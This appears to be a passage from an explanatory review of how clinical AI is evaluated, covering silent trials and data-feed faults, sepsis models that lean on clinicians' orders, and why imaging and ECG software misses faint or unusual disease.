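$$\underbrace{0.778 - 0.767}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(0.778 - 0.783)}_{\text{change over time}} + \underbrace{(0.783 - 0.767)}_{\text{live feed}} = -0.005 + 0.016.$$

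Patients were slightly easier to rank in the second year, but the live feed more than cancelled that gain. The Brier score worsened by 0.026, of which about 0.023 came with the change of year and only 0.003 from the feed. A hospital that saw this pattern would repair the data feed to improve the ranking and recalibrate the model to correct the predicted risks.

These differences are small relative to the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the total fall in AUROC ran from −0.033 to 0.056, so the data are compatible with no fall. The Brier score's level is more striking than its change. Only 0.7% of the stays involved an infection, so a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.7% would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. The Michigan scores, which used each patient's highest daily value, were far too high to read as probabilities in either year. They could still rank patients,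 but a clinician shouldn't have taken a score of 0.4 to mean a 40% risk.

### Finding the inputs to blame

The researchers compared the two routes input by input for every patient and day. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. An input that differs often may carry little weight in the model, so counting mismatches doesn't show which ones matter to its output.

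Swapping in the archived values for past medications made by far the largest difference, as described earlier. Archived current medications raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.774, and archived locations raised it to 0.772. Archived vital signs lowered it to 0.766, and no other group added more than 0.001. Changes of a few thousandths could easily be chance, so only past medications clearly stand out.

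The cause was how the live route assembled the history. It needed 90 days of past medications, but recent entries had not yet reached the warehouse, so the software filled the gap from a different set of tables. It also relied on the changeable inpatient code to decide which earlier visits counted as hospital stays. The fault with locations was simpler. Both routes received the same location codes but processed them differently, which the team could fix by using the same processing code for both.

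Most changes to the archive at Michigan came within 30 days of discharge. A hospital that re-extracts its data sooner may therefore compare the live feed with an archive that is still incomplete, and underestimate the difference between them.

### Newer silent trials

Recent silent trials cover more kinds of system. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model silently at nine hospitals for nearly six months in 2024, before deciding whether to use it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted length of stay at admission to Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model ran silently on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The team grouped the results by month, which helps reveal a sudden change in the data feed.

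*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* applied the method to text, using a system that searches clinical notes for harmful immune reactions to treatment, such as inflammation of the liver or heart. Over three months in 2025, the system processed 884 notes in near-real time without showing the results. Its results matched those of human reviewers on the severity of the reaction in 62% of notes and on the cause in 87%. Performance was lower than on archived notes, and the study attributes the fall to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. Extracting the same notes again from the archive, as was done at Michigan, would show whether the live feed also contributed to the fall.

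*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how they are named and reported. *The silent trial*, an earlier account from a team working on kidney ultrasound, advises choosing a clinic with enough patients to finish the trial within a reasonable time.

That advice is hard to follow when outcomes are rare. Michigan's 188 infections in a year gave a confidence interval of 0.737 to 0.801 for the live AUROC. A three-month trial there would have recorded about 47 infections, and the interval would have been about twice as wide, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. Three months may be enough to find a broken feed, but not to detect a loss of accuracy as small as Michigan's.

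### Delaying and removing inputs

Silent running tests only the delays that occur during the trial. To learn what would happen if, for example, the laboratory interface slowed down, testers can simulate the delay. They take the as-of records, add $d$ hours to the time $a_v$ at which one input became readable, leave everything else unchanged, and run the system again. Removing the input altogether is the extreme case.

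The next table gives invented results for a kidney-injury score with a fixed alert threshold, tested on 200 patients who later developed kidney injury.

| Delay added to creatinine | Patients flagged in time | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 75% |
| 4 hours | 144 | 72% |
| 12 hours | 118 | 59% |
| 24 hours | 86 | 43% |
| Result never arrives | 80 | 40% |

A four-hour delay makes little difference here, while a 24-hour delay is almost as bad as having no test. The hospital could therefore set an alarm for when creatinine results are delayed by more than four hours. Clinicians should also read the charts of the 32 patients who lose their flag at 12 hours, because an average can't show whether they were the sickest.

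Testers should delay all inputs from the same feed together. If the laboratory interface fails, creatinine and potassium both stop arriving, so a test that withholds only creatinine lets the model use potassium results it would not have. Real delays also cluster on busy nights and during system updates. A test that draws its delays from the measured timetable, including nights with long delays, is more realistic than one that adds four hours for every patient. Testers should send the missing result both as a blank and as "pending", in case the system treats a blank as a normal result.

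The method also works for other systems. Testers can withhold an earlier scan from an image reader, or delete a result from the notes given to a language model and see whether its summary reports the result as unavailable.

### Inputs that arrive on time but reflect a suspicion

A system can pass all of these tests and still be of little use as an early warning. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 09:00 and orders a lactate test. The order appears in the record immediately, and at 09:15 a risk score that uses it triggers an alert. The evaluation involves no leakage, since the order was in the record by 09:15, but the doctor learns nothing new from the alert because she already suspected sepsis.

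Yang and colleagues separate this problem from leakage, and their appendix gives it a mathematical form. Imagine a model that reads only whether someone has ordered a lactate test. Let $b_1$ be the share of septic patients whose doctor is worried about sepsis and $b_0$ the share among other patients. Let $q_1$ be the chance of an order when the doctor is worried and $q_0$ the chance when she isn't. If orders depend on the illness only through the doctor's worry, the order rates in septic and other patients differ by

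$$(q_1 - q_0)(b_1 - b_0).$$

With invented values of $q_1 = 0.8$, $q_0 = 0.1$, $b_1 = 0.9$ and $b_0 = 0.2$, the difference is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. For a single yes-or-no input, the AUROC is one half plus half that difference, so the model reaches a respectable 0.75 or so without using any measurements from the patient.

Suppose another hospital orders a lactate test for every patient on arrival. Then $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 1, the difference is zero, and the same model has an AUROC of 0.5. The doctors at the second hospital may be just as good at spotting sepsis, but the test orders there don't depend on whether they suspect it.

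Real models get much of their accuracy from such traces. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) that covered about 42.9 million hospital stays. Its models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, and came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record. These traces are legitimate and useful for ranking patients after doctors have begun to investigate. They become a problem when a hospital buys the model to detect illness that its staff have missed.

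The definition of the outcome can also depend on clinicians' judgement. Sepsis-3, the definition most used in research, requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. Studies commonly treat an order for a culture and antibiotics as evidence of suspicion, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected may never count as a case. *The silent trial* has a similar problem because it defined a blocked kidney by whether surgeons operated, which depended partly on the surgeon and the patient's wishes.

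The recorded time of onset may also come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* showed 153 clinicians short descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Most published tests would count a model's warning two hours before that time as early, but these clinicians would already have treated the patient.

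### The Epic Sepsis Model as a worked case

The Epic Sepsis Model has the longest public record of tests on this point. Epic released version 1 in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the weights on its inputs small, and its inputs included antibiotic orders. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic's own studies at three sites gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, a confidence interval without a central estimate.

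Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. This was lower than the developer's figure, partly because the developer had defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that the developer had identified sepsis by billing codes alone, which his team considered imprecise. Later studies had results similar to the lower figure, and the pooled AUROC in the meta-analysis was 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals.

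Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much of the accuracy came before doctors had acted. They calculated the AUROC for 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, using three different cut-off times. For each stay they kept the highest score before the cut-off.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
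|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) likened the model's accuracy before these orders to a coin toss.

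Version 2 appeared in 2022, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 stays at four health systems. The AUROC fell only slightly when they moved the cut-off from when patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

| Health system | Before Sepsis-3 criteria | Before the first order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
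| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The improvement is probably real, because version 1 did worse on the same stays and by the same rules. But the hospitals depended on sepsis alerts for care, so version 2 was already alerting staff while the researchers collected the data. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders made the patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis. The researchers saw no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

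The model's alerts still place a heavy load on staff. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. When each prediction is counted separately, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Michigan's figures imply about 6,100 flagged stays in four months, or roughly 50 a day, including about seven a day that involved sepsis. Many alerts came just after admission. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were false.

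The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

### Recognition proxies and their weaknesses

No record shows when a clinician first suspects an illness, so studies use a recognition proxy, a recorded event taken as a sign of that suspicion. Yang and colleagues compare four groups of events.

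| Proxy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | "Possible sepsis" in a ward-round note | Staff may write it late or not at all |
| Tests and consultations | Blood culture, lactate, scan | May be routine rather than a sign of worry |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, transfer to intensive care | Usually comes after the doctor has decided |
| Diagnosis records | Discharge code, complication register | May come days later |

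The proxy fixes the size of the apparent lead. If a model raises an alert at 10:00 and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 14:00, the warning came four hours early. If a doctor ordered blood cultures at 09:00, the alert came an hour after recognition:

$$\underbrace{14{:}00 - 10{:}00}_{4\text{ hours}} = \underbrace{(09{:}00 - 10{:}00)}_{-1\text{ hour}} + \underbrace{(14{:}00 - 09{:}00)}_{5\text{ hours}}.$$

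Yang and colleagues prove that a model can have a perfect AUROC for the disease and alert any length of time before the disease is recorded, even though every alert comes after the proxy.

For version 1, Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.61 before the first order for fluids, 0.55 before any treatment order, 0.53 before the first blood culture and 0.49 before any diagnostic order. A developer who reports only one proxy could pick the most favourable, so a buyer should ask for results with several proxies, chosen before the analysis. Local habits also matter. In that study, 38.0% of lactate orders came from an order set, a bundle of tests that a doctor can request together. Such an order may follow a protocol, and US quality rules that encourage early sepsis treatment give hospitals a reason to have one.

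The proxy can also overlap with the definition of the outcome. Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order and found no fall in accuracy for Sepsis-3. But they already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to the earliest culture or antibiotic, so the restriction probably removed very little. The AUROC did fall slightly with a definition that dates onset to abnormal vital signs and organ damage.

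### Why the drop does not measure the clinicians' share

Yang and colleagues reject the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 as a measure of how much of the model's accuracy came from clinicians' actions, because an earlier cut-off also changes other things. The model has fewer results to work with, the outcome is further away, and the patients left in the comparison may be different.

Dutta and colleagues' results before the first lactate order are confusing. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that had simply lost useful information should have done worse on both. The restriction probably removed many patients who never had a lactate test, most of them plainly well. Removing these easy cases would lower the AUROC, and the larger share of septic patients would raise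 the area under the precision–recall curve. The same study supports this explanation, because the AUROC was also 0.75, with no restriction on orders, among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis.

Keeping the highest score per stay adds another distortion. In the Michigan data, patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. Imagine a model that produces an independent random number every hour. A septic patient gets 5 numbers before the cut-off and the other patient gets 86, so the chance that the highest belongs to the septic patient is

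$$\frac{5}{5+86} \approx 0.05.$$

A useless model would then have an AUROC of 0.05 instead of 0.5. Counting scores up to discharge biases the AUROC upward instead, because septic patients stayed for a median of 268 hours. The same random numbers would then give $268/(268+86) \approx 0.76$. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the true distortion is much smaller, but 0.87 probably still overstates version 1's performance, and 0.62 and 0.47 may understate it. The 2026 study of version 2 also judged whole stays by whether any score crossed the threshold, so this bias can't explain why version 2 did better.

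Removing the later scores doesn't eliminate all trace of clinical judgement either. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may take the pulse every hour instead of every four, long before anyone orders a test, and the model can detect the extra readings.

Kamran and colleagues used two checks that help explain why a model loses accuracy at an earlier cut-off. They grouped septic patients by how many orders were in the record when treatment began, so that they could compare like with like. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. If such a model loses as much accuracy as the commercial one at the earlier cut-off, sparse data are a better explanation than the commercial model picking up clinicians' suspicion from their orders.

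### Testing for recognition ahead of the clinicians

Yang and colleagues ask for an independent judgement of when an illness became noticeable to support any claim that a model detects it before staff do. Their example is the third day after pancreatic surgery, when fluid may leak from the join. Reviewers see only the observations, drain fluid and results available by 06:00, and decide whether the patient is recovering normally. They don't know how the patient fared or what the model predicted, and the cases include patients who recovered without trouble. They then judge the record at later times, and each answer is locked before they see more.

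Suppose the reviewers find nothing wrong at 06:00 and a clear departure at 12:00, and the surgeon orders a scan at 18:00. The illness then became recognisable between 06:00 and 12:00. An alert at 15:00 would come after the evidence was sufficient and three hours before the scan order used as the proxy, as the claim requires. An alert at 05:00 would be a forecast, and one at 09:00 would be ambiguous. The hospital must also count false alerts across all the patients reviewed, since a model that alerts constantly will alert before nearly every order.

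The proposal is a viewpoint and reports no data, so it does not show how well reviewers would agree or what the work would cost. Because expert reviewers are expensive, Yang and colleagues suggest limiting them to a planned sample of patients or replacing them with validated rules where the illness allows it. The model must run silently throughout, because its alerts would otherwise prompt the orders used as the proxy. If a hospital has evidence only for patients whom doctors are already investigating, it can approve the model for ranking those patients and withhold approval for early warning on the wards.

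## Why image and signal readers take unusual disease for normal

When a system reads disease on a scan or heart tracing as normal, the cause is usually how developers trained the system, labelled its examples or set its alert threshold.

### Training for the average

Developers train an image reader on labelled examples, adjusting its internal weights to make its average error as small as they can. Suppose a training set has 10,000 chest X-rays. Of these, 1,000 show a disease, and 50 of the 1,000 show an unusual form of it. If $E_{\text{unusual}}$ is the average error on those 50 images and $E_{\text{rest}}$ the average error on the other 9,950, training minimises

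$$E = 0.995\,E_{\text{rest}} + 0.005\,E_{\text{unusual}}.$$

An adjustment that corrects ten of the unusual images but causes errors on eleven others makes $E$ worse, so it is not kept in training. In practice the penalty is larger when the model is confidently wrong, which gives rare images somewhat more influence than they would have if every error counted equally. A large network may also memorise the 50 images and then fail on the next patient with the same form of the disease.

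### One label for several forms of a disease

Developers could give unusual images more weight if they knew which images were unusual, but most datasets have only one label per disease. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some at its edge. A test that gives one figure for the label combines the results for all these tumours.

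The next table shows how much such a figure can hide in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a disease, 50 of whom have an unusual form.

| Form of the disease | People | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 950 | 912 | 38 | 96% |
| Unusual | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 937 | 63 | 93.7% |

The system misses half of the unusual cases, yet its overall sensitivity is only 2.3 points lower than its sensitivity for typical ones. If it missed all 50, the overall figure would still be 91.2%. In a test with 200 sick people, chance alone can move the result by about three points either way, so nobody would notice the loss. The same software would also look much worse at a referral hospital where 30% of patients have the unusual form:

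$$0.70 \times 96\% + 0.30 \times 50\% = 82.2\%.$$

Subtle signs and wrong labels, as well as rarity, can make a model do badly on a subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model to sort X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. The AUROC was 0.98 for metal implants, which appeared in only 11% of cases, but 0.76 for worn joints, which appeared in 43%. Metal is bright and hard to mistake, while wear can be subtle. The original labels had also marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal, so many were labeled normal in the training data. Similarly, a hip-fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones.

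### A companion sign in place of the disease

A model can also learn to detect something that often accompanies the disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, looking at how it detected pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. A radiologist who went through the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images did have one. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, against 0.87 overall. (The three figures don't quite fit together. An 80:20 mixture would give 0.91 if all the comparisons used the same X-rays without pneumothorax.)

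Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on someone finding the air. The sepsis scores that relied on lactate orders had a similar fault, because they too picked up doctors' response to the disease. Testers can remove late orders from a record by choosing an earlier cut-off time, but a drain is part of the image, so they need to score images without drains separately.

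### No answer for the unfamiliar

Many image readers have only two possible answers, disease or no disease. The last step typically turns a weighted sum of image features into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w \cdot x)}}.$$

Here $x$ stands for the features measured in the image, $w$ for their learned weights, and $b$ for a starting value, which is usually well below zero when the disease is rare in the training data. If a scan has none of the learned features, $w \cdot x$ is close to zero, and with $b = -4$ the score is about 0.02. A healthy lung gets that score, but a lung with a disease unlike anything in the training data may get it too. A "normal" result therefore means only that the system detected none of the features it had learned.

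A longer list of possible findings helps only with the diseases on the list. Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment*, tested a CT service that looks for 16 findings, which do not include blood clots in the lung arteries. In one scan the service marked such a clot as enlarged lymph nodes, which are on the list and occur in the same place. A radiologist who checked the mark might well have recognised the clot, but the service might not have marked it at all if it had looked less like a lymph node.

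Some older programs for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) had more answers to choose from. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (2021) describes a test of software on 200 tracings recorded before patients reached hospital. The software recognised only 58 of 100 heart attacks of the classic type. It most often labelled the tracings it missed as too poor in quality to interpret, or as abnormal but unconfirmed. Unlike "normal", either label gives a paramedic a reason to look again.

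### A threshold that cuts off faint cases

A system may give a diseased image a raised score that still falls below the alert threshold. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women in the German breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a commercial system, Transpara, gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counted as a flag. The software missed 13 of the 115 cancers that it and the radiologists found between them.

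Eight of the 13 had a score of 9. The researchers calculated the effect of also flagging scores of 9 based on a density (a whitish area that may be a lump) while dropping the weaker flags based only on specks of calcium. The software would have caught five more cancers, raising its sensitivity from 88.7% to 93.0%, but it would have flagged 1,759 women instead of 1,223.

A lower threshold would have done little to catch the other five cases. Four had scores of 2, 2, 6 and 7, and the software gave the fifth a 10 because of a finding in the healthy breast. Anyone who investigates a missed case should therefore look up its score first. A score just under the threshold suggests that the threshold is too high for faint disease, while a very low score suggests that the model did not recognise the disease at all.

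### What a CT service missed

Nechaev and colleagues ran the 16-finding service on 229 chest and abdominal scans from Spanish hospitals. Four radiologists read the same scans, and two senior radiologists decided the correct answers. The service's maker employs some of the study's authors. The software missed 161 findings, including 70 cysts smaller than 5 mm that needed no follow-up. But 20 of the missed findings could have changed the patient's treatment or main diagnosis. These were eight liver lesions, three enlarged lymph nodes in the chest, two kidney lesions, two adrenal lesions, two areas of collapsed lung, a lung nodule, a spine with low bone density and a urinary stone.

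Each radiologist missed between 470 and 562 findings. The software also had a higher overall AUROC, at 0.88 against 0.78 to 0.81 for the radiologists. The results for individual findings were more mixed.

| Finding | AUROC of the software | AUROC of the four radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Widened lung artery | 0.96 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Compression fracture of the spine | 0.94 | 0.55–0.60 |
| Low bone density in the spine | 0.90 | 0.50–0.51 |
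| Enlarged lymph nodes in the chest | 0.85 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Liver masses | 0.79 | 0.85–0.97 |
| Kidney masses | 0.78 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Urinary stones | 0.52 | 0.77–0.82 |

The software did best where it could measure a width or a density and compare it with a fixed limit. The radiologists almost never reported low bone density, as shown by their AUROC of about 0.50 and very few false alarms. Since 126 scans had it, it accounts for roughly a quarter of each radiologist's misses. Every radiologist did better than the software on liver and kidney masses, where a miss is more likely to mean an undiagnosed cancer.

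Most of the 20 serious misses were probably faint or small rather than strange. The study lists small lesions in solid organs as a weakness of the software, and one of its examples is a liver mass with a poor blood supply, possibly a cancer that had spread from elsewhere. The stones are a separate case, because many patients had received contrast dye, which makes stones harder to see. The study compares only totals, so it doesn't show which of the 20 the radiologists also missed. Their scores for liver and kidney masses suggest that they would have found most of the masses among the 20.

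### Cancers that mammography software missed

Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies of mammography software published between 2019 and 2022, covering 447,676 examinations. Only three described the cancers the software missed. At a Transpara threshold of 9, the software missed a cancer in 0.12% of examinations. This rate looks small because more than 99% of women screened have no cancer. In one of the larger studies, conducted in Norway, the software missed 212 of 957 cancers (22%).

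More than half of those 212 were interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds after radiologists have also judged the mammogram normal. In a smaller Swedish study, six of the seven missed cancers appeared as a mass with spikes radiating from it, a textbook sign of breast cancer. These cancers were ordinary but hard to see, probably because the women had dense breast tissue.

Two recent studies compare the cancers that software missed with those that people missed. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues selected 26 cancers on which a commercial system and at least one radiologist had disagreed, and asked 14 radiologists to describe them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) covers 95 cancers and counts those missed by at least one human first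 reader.

| Study | Missed by software | Typical size | Missed by people | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Winkel and colleagues | 15 | 9.0 mm (median) | 11 | 21.0 mm (median) |
| *Human–AI interaction* | 8 | 10.4 mm (mean) | 15 | 16.2 mm (mean) |

In both studies, the cancers the software missed were smaller than those people missed. Radiologists in the first study described the shapes of both groups similarly but rated the software's misses "very likely" malignant less often, in 19.5% of readings against 32.5%. That difference could be due to chance, and the radiologists agreed poorly with one another. Still, the pattern suggests that the software tended to miss small, faint cancers, while people overlooked some large ones that looked suspicious on a second reading.

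Size is only part of the explanation. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, the software found 36 of the 39 invasive cancers up to 10 mm across, while an average reader found 28. The two studies used different products. Van Winkel and colleagues also chose only cancers on which software and people had disagreed, so their sample doesn't measure how well the software finds small cancers in general.

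A cancer can also be unusual for a radiologist but not for the software. Lobular cancer spreads in thin lines of cells and often forms no lump, so people find it hard to see. It accounted for six of the 15 cancers that human first readers missed in the 2026 study. In the German study, the software found 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while an average reader found seven. Results elsewhere vary, and *Unique Molecular Alteration of Lobular Breast Cancer* (2025) cites sensitivities of 80% and 96.6% from two other studies. A likely reason for the difference is that the products were trained on different numbers of lobular cancers, which makers seldom publish.

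The closest example in these studies of an unusual presentation read as normal is a group of triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that common breast cancer drugs act on and tend to grow fast. The German software missed four of 12, while an average reader would have missed about two. With so few cases, the difference may be chance. But three of the four missed cancers scored 2, 6 and 7, far below the threshold, and appeared as plain densities without spikes or calcium specks. A benign cyst can look much the same, which may be why the model gave them low scores.

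### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

When software signs off a chest X-ray alone, no second reader can catch a missed case. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) review this use from a British perspective in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. One company, Oxipit, has European approval for software that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality, but UK rules still require a human to sign every report.

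Studies cited in the review report sensitivities above 99%, at specificities between 28% and 67%. The low specificity is deliberate. Developers set the threshold so that the software passes only the X-rays it scores as clearly normal and sends everything else to a radiologist. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), between 1% and 20% of screening chest X-rays show disease. For 10,000 X-rays, of which 10% are abnormal, a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50% give these numbers:

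$$\text{missed} = 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10, \qquad \text{normal and signed off} = 9{,}000 \times 0.50 = 4{,}500.$$

About one in 450 of the signed-off reports would be wrong. That may be better than a tired radiologist would do, but the sensitivity doesn't show which ten patients were missed. If 20 of the 1,000 abnormal X-rays show a rare form of disease and the software misses half of them, those could account for all ten misses, and the overall sensitivity would still be 99%.

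The review doesn't say whether the missed X-rays were unusual or merely faint, which is hard to judge partly because studies define "normal" differently. Some don't count an X-ray as normal if it shows any old scar or harmless variant, while others allow minor findings. An old scar might be unremarkable in an elderly patient with lung disease but worth a second look in a healthy 25-year-old. A correct reading of "normal" can also mislead if nobody considers the patient's history. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

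The closest comparison with people comes from software that drafts reports for radiologists. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers found missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of the software's reports and 17.8% of ratings of the radiologists' reports. These similar rates don't show whether the software and the radiologists missed the same findings. Both rates are far higher than the 1% miss rate implied by a sensitivity of 99%, because any omitted finding can count as a miss in a full report, while a sign-off system only has to detect that something is wrong.

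### Heart tracings called normal

The classic ECG sign of a blocked heart artery is ST elevation, where one segment of the tracing sits too high. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* (2026) reports that about a third of complete blockages don't produce it on the first tracing. The conventional software built into ECG machines follows written rules that depend heavily on this sign. Its developers wrote those rules for the usual presentation, so it fails in the same way as software that learns from averaged examples.

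Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"*, studied 42 patients who had a heart attack from a blocked or badly narrowed artery. Conventional software had called at least one of each patient's tracings normal, and in 37 patients this was the first tracing. A newer neural network flagged 34 of the 42 first tracings. Slight ST elevation was present in 81% of the tracings labelled normal, and four tracings even met the standard criteria for ST elevation.

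The cases came mostly from one expert's teaching blog, and he had recognised the heart attack on every patient's tracing. One of the study's authors works for the neural network's maker. The series is good evidence that such misses happen and that a skilled reader can catch them, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

Estimates of how often ECG software misses a heart attack appear to conflict. Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*, followed 2,275 emergency patients whose tracing the software had called normal or otherwise normal. None had a final diagnosis of a heart attack or a related emergency. But Dr. Smith's ECG Blog reports a review of 394 patients treated for a confirmed blockage between 2016 and 2022, and in 16 (4.1%) the software had labelled the first tracing normal.

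Both results can be right, because the first study starts from normal tracings and the second from heart attacks. Imagine 10,000 emergency tracings, 50 of them from patients with a blocked artery. The software calls 4,000 tracings normal, about the same share as at the hospital in the first study, and these include 4% of the 50, or two patients. Among 2,275 normal tracings, one would then expect

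$$2{,}275 \times \frac{2}{4{,}000} \approx 1.1$$

missed blockages, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-1.1}$, about one in three. The first study also looked for heart attacks with ST elevation, so it was less suited to finding blockages without it, and it did not follow patients after they went home. The second counted only patients for whom staff had raised the alarm, so its 4.1% is probably too low.

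According to the blog, emergency doctors recognised at the time about a third of the abnormal tracings that the software wrongly labelled normal. Since the doctors missed most of them too, a faint sign seems a better explanation than a fault peculiar to the software.

Newer models narrow the gap but do not close it. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2026) tested one on 2,523 American patients whom doctors had sent for emergency heart imaging. Among those whose heart attack was traced to a specific artery, the model flagged 96.3% when the artery was blocked or nearly blocked, and 86.9% when blood was flowing normally again by the time of the scan. Doctors had suspected a heart attack in all of these patients, so the results are little evidence of how well the model detects heart attacks that nobody suspected.

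High sensitivity for one form of a disease can hide poor detection of its other forms. *AI-Enabled regional tele-ECG cloud platform and improving access to cardiovascular diagnosis* (2026) reports that a Chinese system had a sensitivity of 98.15% for heart attacks with ST elevation, which corresponds to 53 of 54 patients. The system flagged 62 of 97 acute heart attacks of all kinds. If the 54 are among the 97 and both counts use the same flag, it found only nine of the other 43.

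### Disease that software finds and people miss

People miss disease too, and software finds some of what they miss. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, adding software to two human readers caught ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, raising the total found by 9.5%, from 105 to 115. The number of women whose mammograms needed a joint discussion also rose, from 1,403 to 2,264, and 149 more women had to come back for further tests.

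*Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (2026) describes a model that detects blocked arteries from heart tracings. At two hospitals not involved in its development, the model had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for clinicians and 0.75 for commercial software on the same patients.

The extra cancers that software finds don't necessarily make up for the ones it misses. All nine invasive cancers that only the German software found were of a slow-growing type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. If a hospital replaced one of its two readers with the software, the number of cancers found would probably rise from 105 to about 111, but four or five that a second reader would have caught would be missed, and some of those might be aggressive.

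The German study also can't count the cancers that everyone missed, because it ended before interval cancers could appear. Readers and software both found 92 of the cancers. If their misses were unrelated, the true total would be about

$$\frac{105 \times 102}{92} \approx 116,$$

so only one more cancer would have escaped them all. The German programme's own records suggest many more. Between 2011 and 2016 it detected about 71% of cancers, and if that still holds, 105 cancers found by two readers imply a total near 148. About 33 would then have escaped both the readers and the software, some of them because they grew after the screening.

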